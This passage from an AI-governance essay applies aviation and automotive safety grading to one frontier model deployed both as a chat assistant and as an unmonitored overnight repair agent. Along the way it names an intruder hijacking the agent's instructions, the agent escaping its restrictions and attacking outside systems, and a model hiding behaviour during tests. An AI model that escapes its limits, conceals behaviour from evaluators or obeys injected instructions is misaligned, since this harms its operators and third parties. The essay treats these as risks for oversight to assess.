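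Current practice falls well short of this. NPR reports that leading developers promised at the White House in September 2026 to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The promise is voluntary, and outside evaluators still have less power than the companies they assess. A simple improvement would be to let companies choose their own auditor for lower tiers and have a regulator choose one for the highest. This would remove a temptation for auditors to be lenient, though it would not help if they all used the same inadequate tests.

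The most valuable practice to borrow may be EASA's refusal to grant approval while methods are lacking, as with its cap on criticality. AVERI's recommendations take almost the opposite approach, starting from the audits that are possible now. If harm determined the assurance level, a model in OpenAI's Critical tier might well need AAL-3 or AAL-4. A regulator who followed EASA's reasoning would then withhold approval until auditors could work at that level.

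Developers would object that refusing to approve a careful company's model only helps its rivals. This is a serious objection to banning a model, especially if other countries allow similar ones, but a weaker objection to banning particular uses. A regulator could approve a model for supervised work but not for unsupervised work on the open internet, and the company would still have a product to sell.

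### One model as an assistant and as an agent

Suppose a logistics company uses the same frontier model, which is good at finding security flaws, in two ways. During the day, the model is a chat assistant that answers employees' questions and has no tools. At night, it is an agent that finds and repairs faults in the company's software, with full internet access and nobody monitoring it.

| | Chat assistant | Night agent |
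|---|---|---|
| AI level on EASA's scale | 1B: the user decides whether to follow the advice | 3B: nobody can intervene |
| Likely accident | An employee follows bad advice | The agent deletes or damages important data |
| Worst accident | Bad advice about a dangerous load | The agent attacks systems outside the company |
| Worst deliberate misuse | An employee gets help with an attack or a weapon | An intruder takes over the agent's instructions |

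The AI levels are easy to assign, and the chat assistant's accidents are fairly easy to grade. The company can list the subjects employees ask about, and a competent employee can check an answer before acting on it. If bad advice about hazardous cargo could kill somebody, the company can restrict that subject or require a second source. An ordinary hazard analysis works for this assistant, and auditors could test its answers on a sample of real questions.

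Misuse is much harder to grade. Car makers lower a hazard's ASIL when the driver can prevent the harm, but an employee who wants a weapon is the source of the danger. ISO 21448 excludes deliberate abuse. If the company also excludes it, the assistant gets a low grade however much information it can provide about biological weapons. If the company includes abuse, someone has to estimate how much the assistant raises the chance of an attack.

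Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting such an estimate into stages and giving them to separate assessors. For a biological weapon, the stages are having the idea, acquiring the material, producing enough of it, preparing it and releasing it. Suppose the final estimate is the product of five factors and each assessor is typically wrong by a factor of three. If their errors are independent, some will cancel out, and the result will typically be wrong by a factor of about

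3^√5 ≈ 12.

If all five estimates are too optimistic by a factor of 3, the result will be wrong by a factor of 3⁵ = 243. The probability targets for levels B and C in aviation differ by a factor of only 100, so a shared bias could put the assistant in the wrong grade without any assessor making an unusual mistake.

The assessors also need a baseline for the assistant, which could be a world without AI or one in which the employee can use a competitor's model. The second baseline makes any model look nearly harmless if another company has already released a similar one. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company could then behave recklessly because it expects the others to do so.

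Even accidents are difficult to grade for the night agent. The worst outcome is probably a week of very costly disruption if the agent can reach only the company's own computers, but it might be an attack on a power supplier if the agent can break into other systems. To grade the severity, assessors must judge whether the model could get past its restrictions and whether it ever would. Judging whether it could depends on how well testers elicit its capabilities, and judging whether it would depends on behaviour that the model may hide during tests.

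Good results from the chat assistant would not answer either question. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* reports that AgentSafetyBench tested sixteen popular agents, whose score was 68.4% for safe content but only 30.4% for safe behaviour. The newest models may do considerably better, but the gap shows why the company can't use the assistant's record as evidence that the agent is safe.

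If the assessors nevertheless agree that the agent could cause an accident that kills a thousand people, they then have to choose an acceptable probability for it. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits in other industries and countries, which range from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ a year for an accident of this size. To show by testing, with 95% confidence, that all its agents together meet even the loosest limit, the company would have to run them for about three million years without such an accident.

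Aviation works around this problem with trusted development practices and independent backups. The company has no comparable practices for its agent. A second copy of the model would not be an independent backup, because both copies could respond to the same malicious instruction.

On present evidence, a regulator could reasonably approve the chat assistant for the company's ordinary questions and treat misuse as a separate problem for the model's developer. The regulator should not approve the night agent as it stands. The company could limit the agent's internet access to a short list of sites, keep copies of the data it changes, and have an engineer review each repair in the morning before it takes effect. The agent would then be close to EASA's Level 2, and the company could undo most of its accidents. The regulator would still have to judge whether a model that is good at finding security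 flaws would stay within that list.
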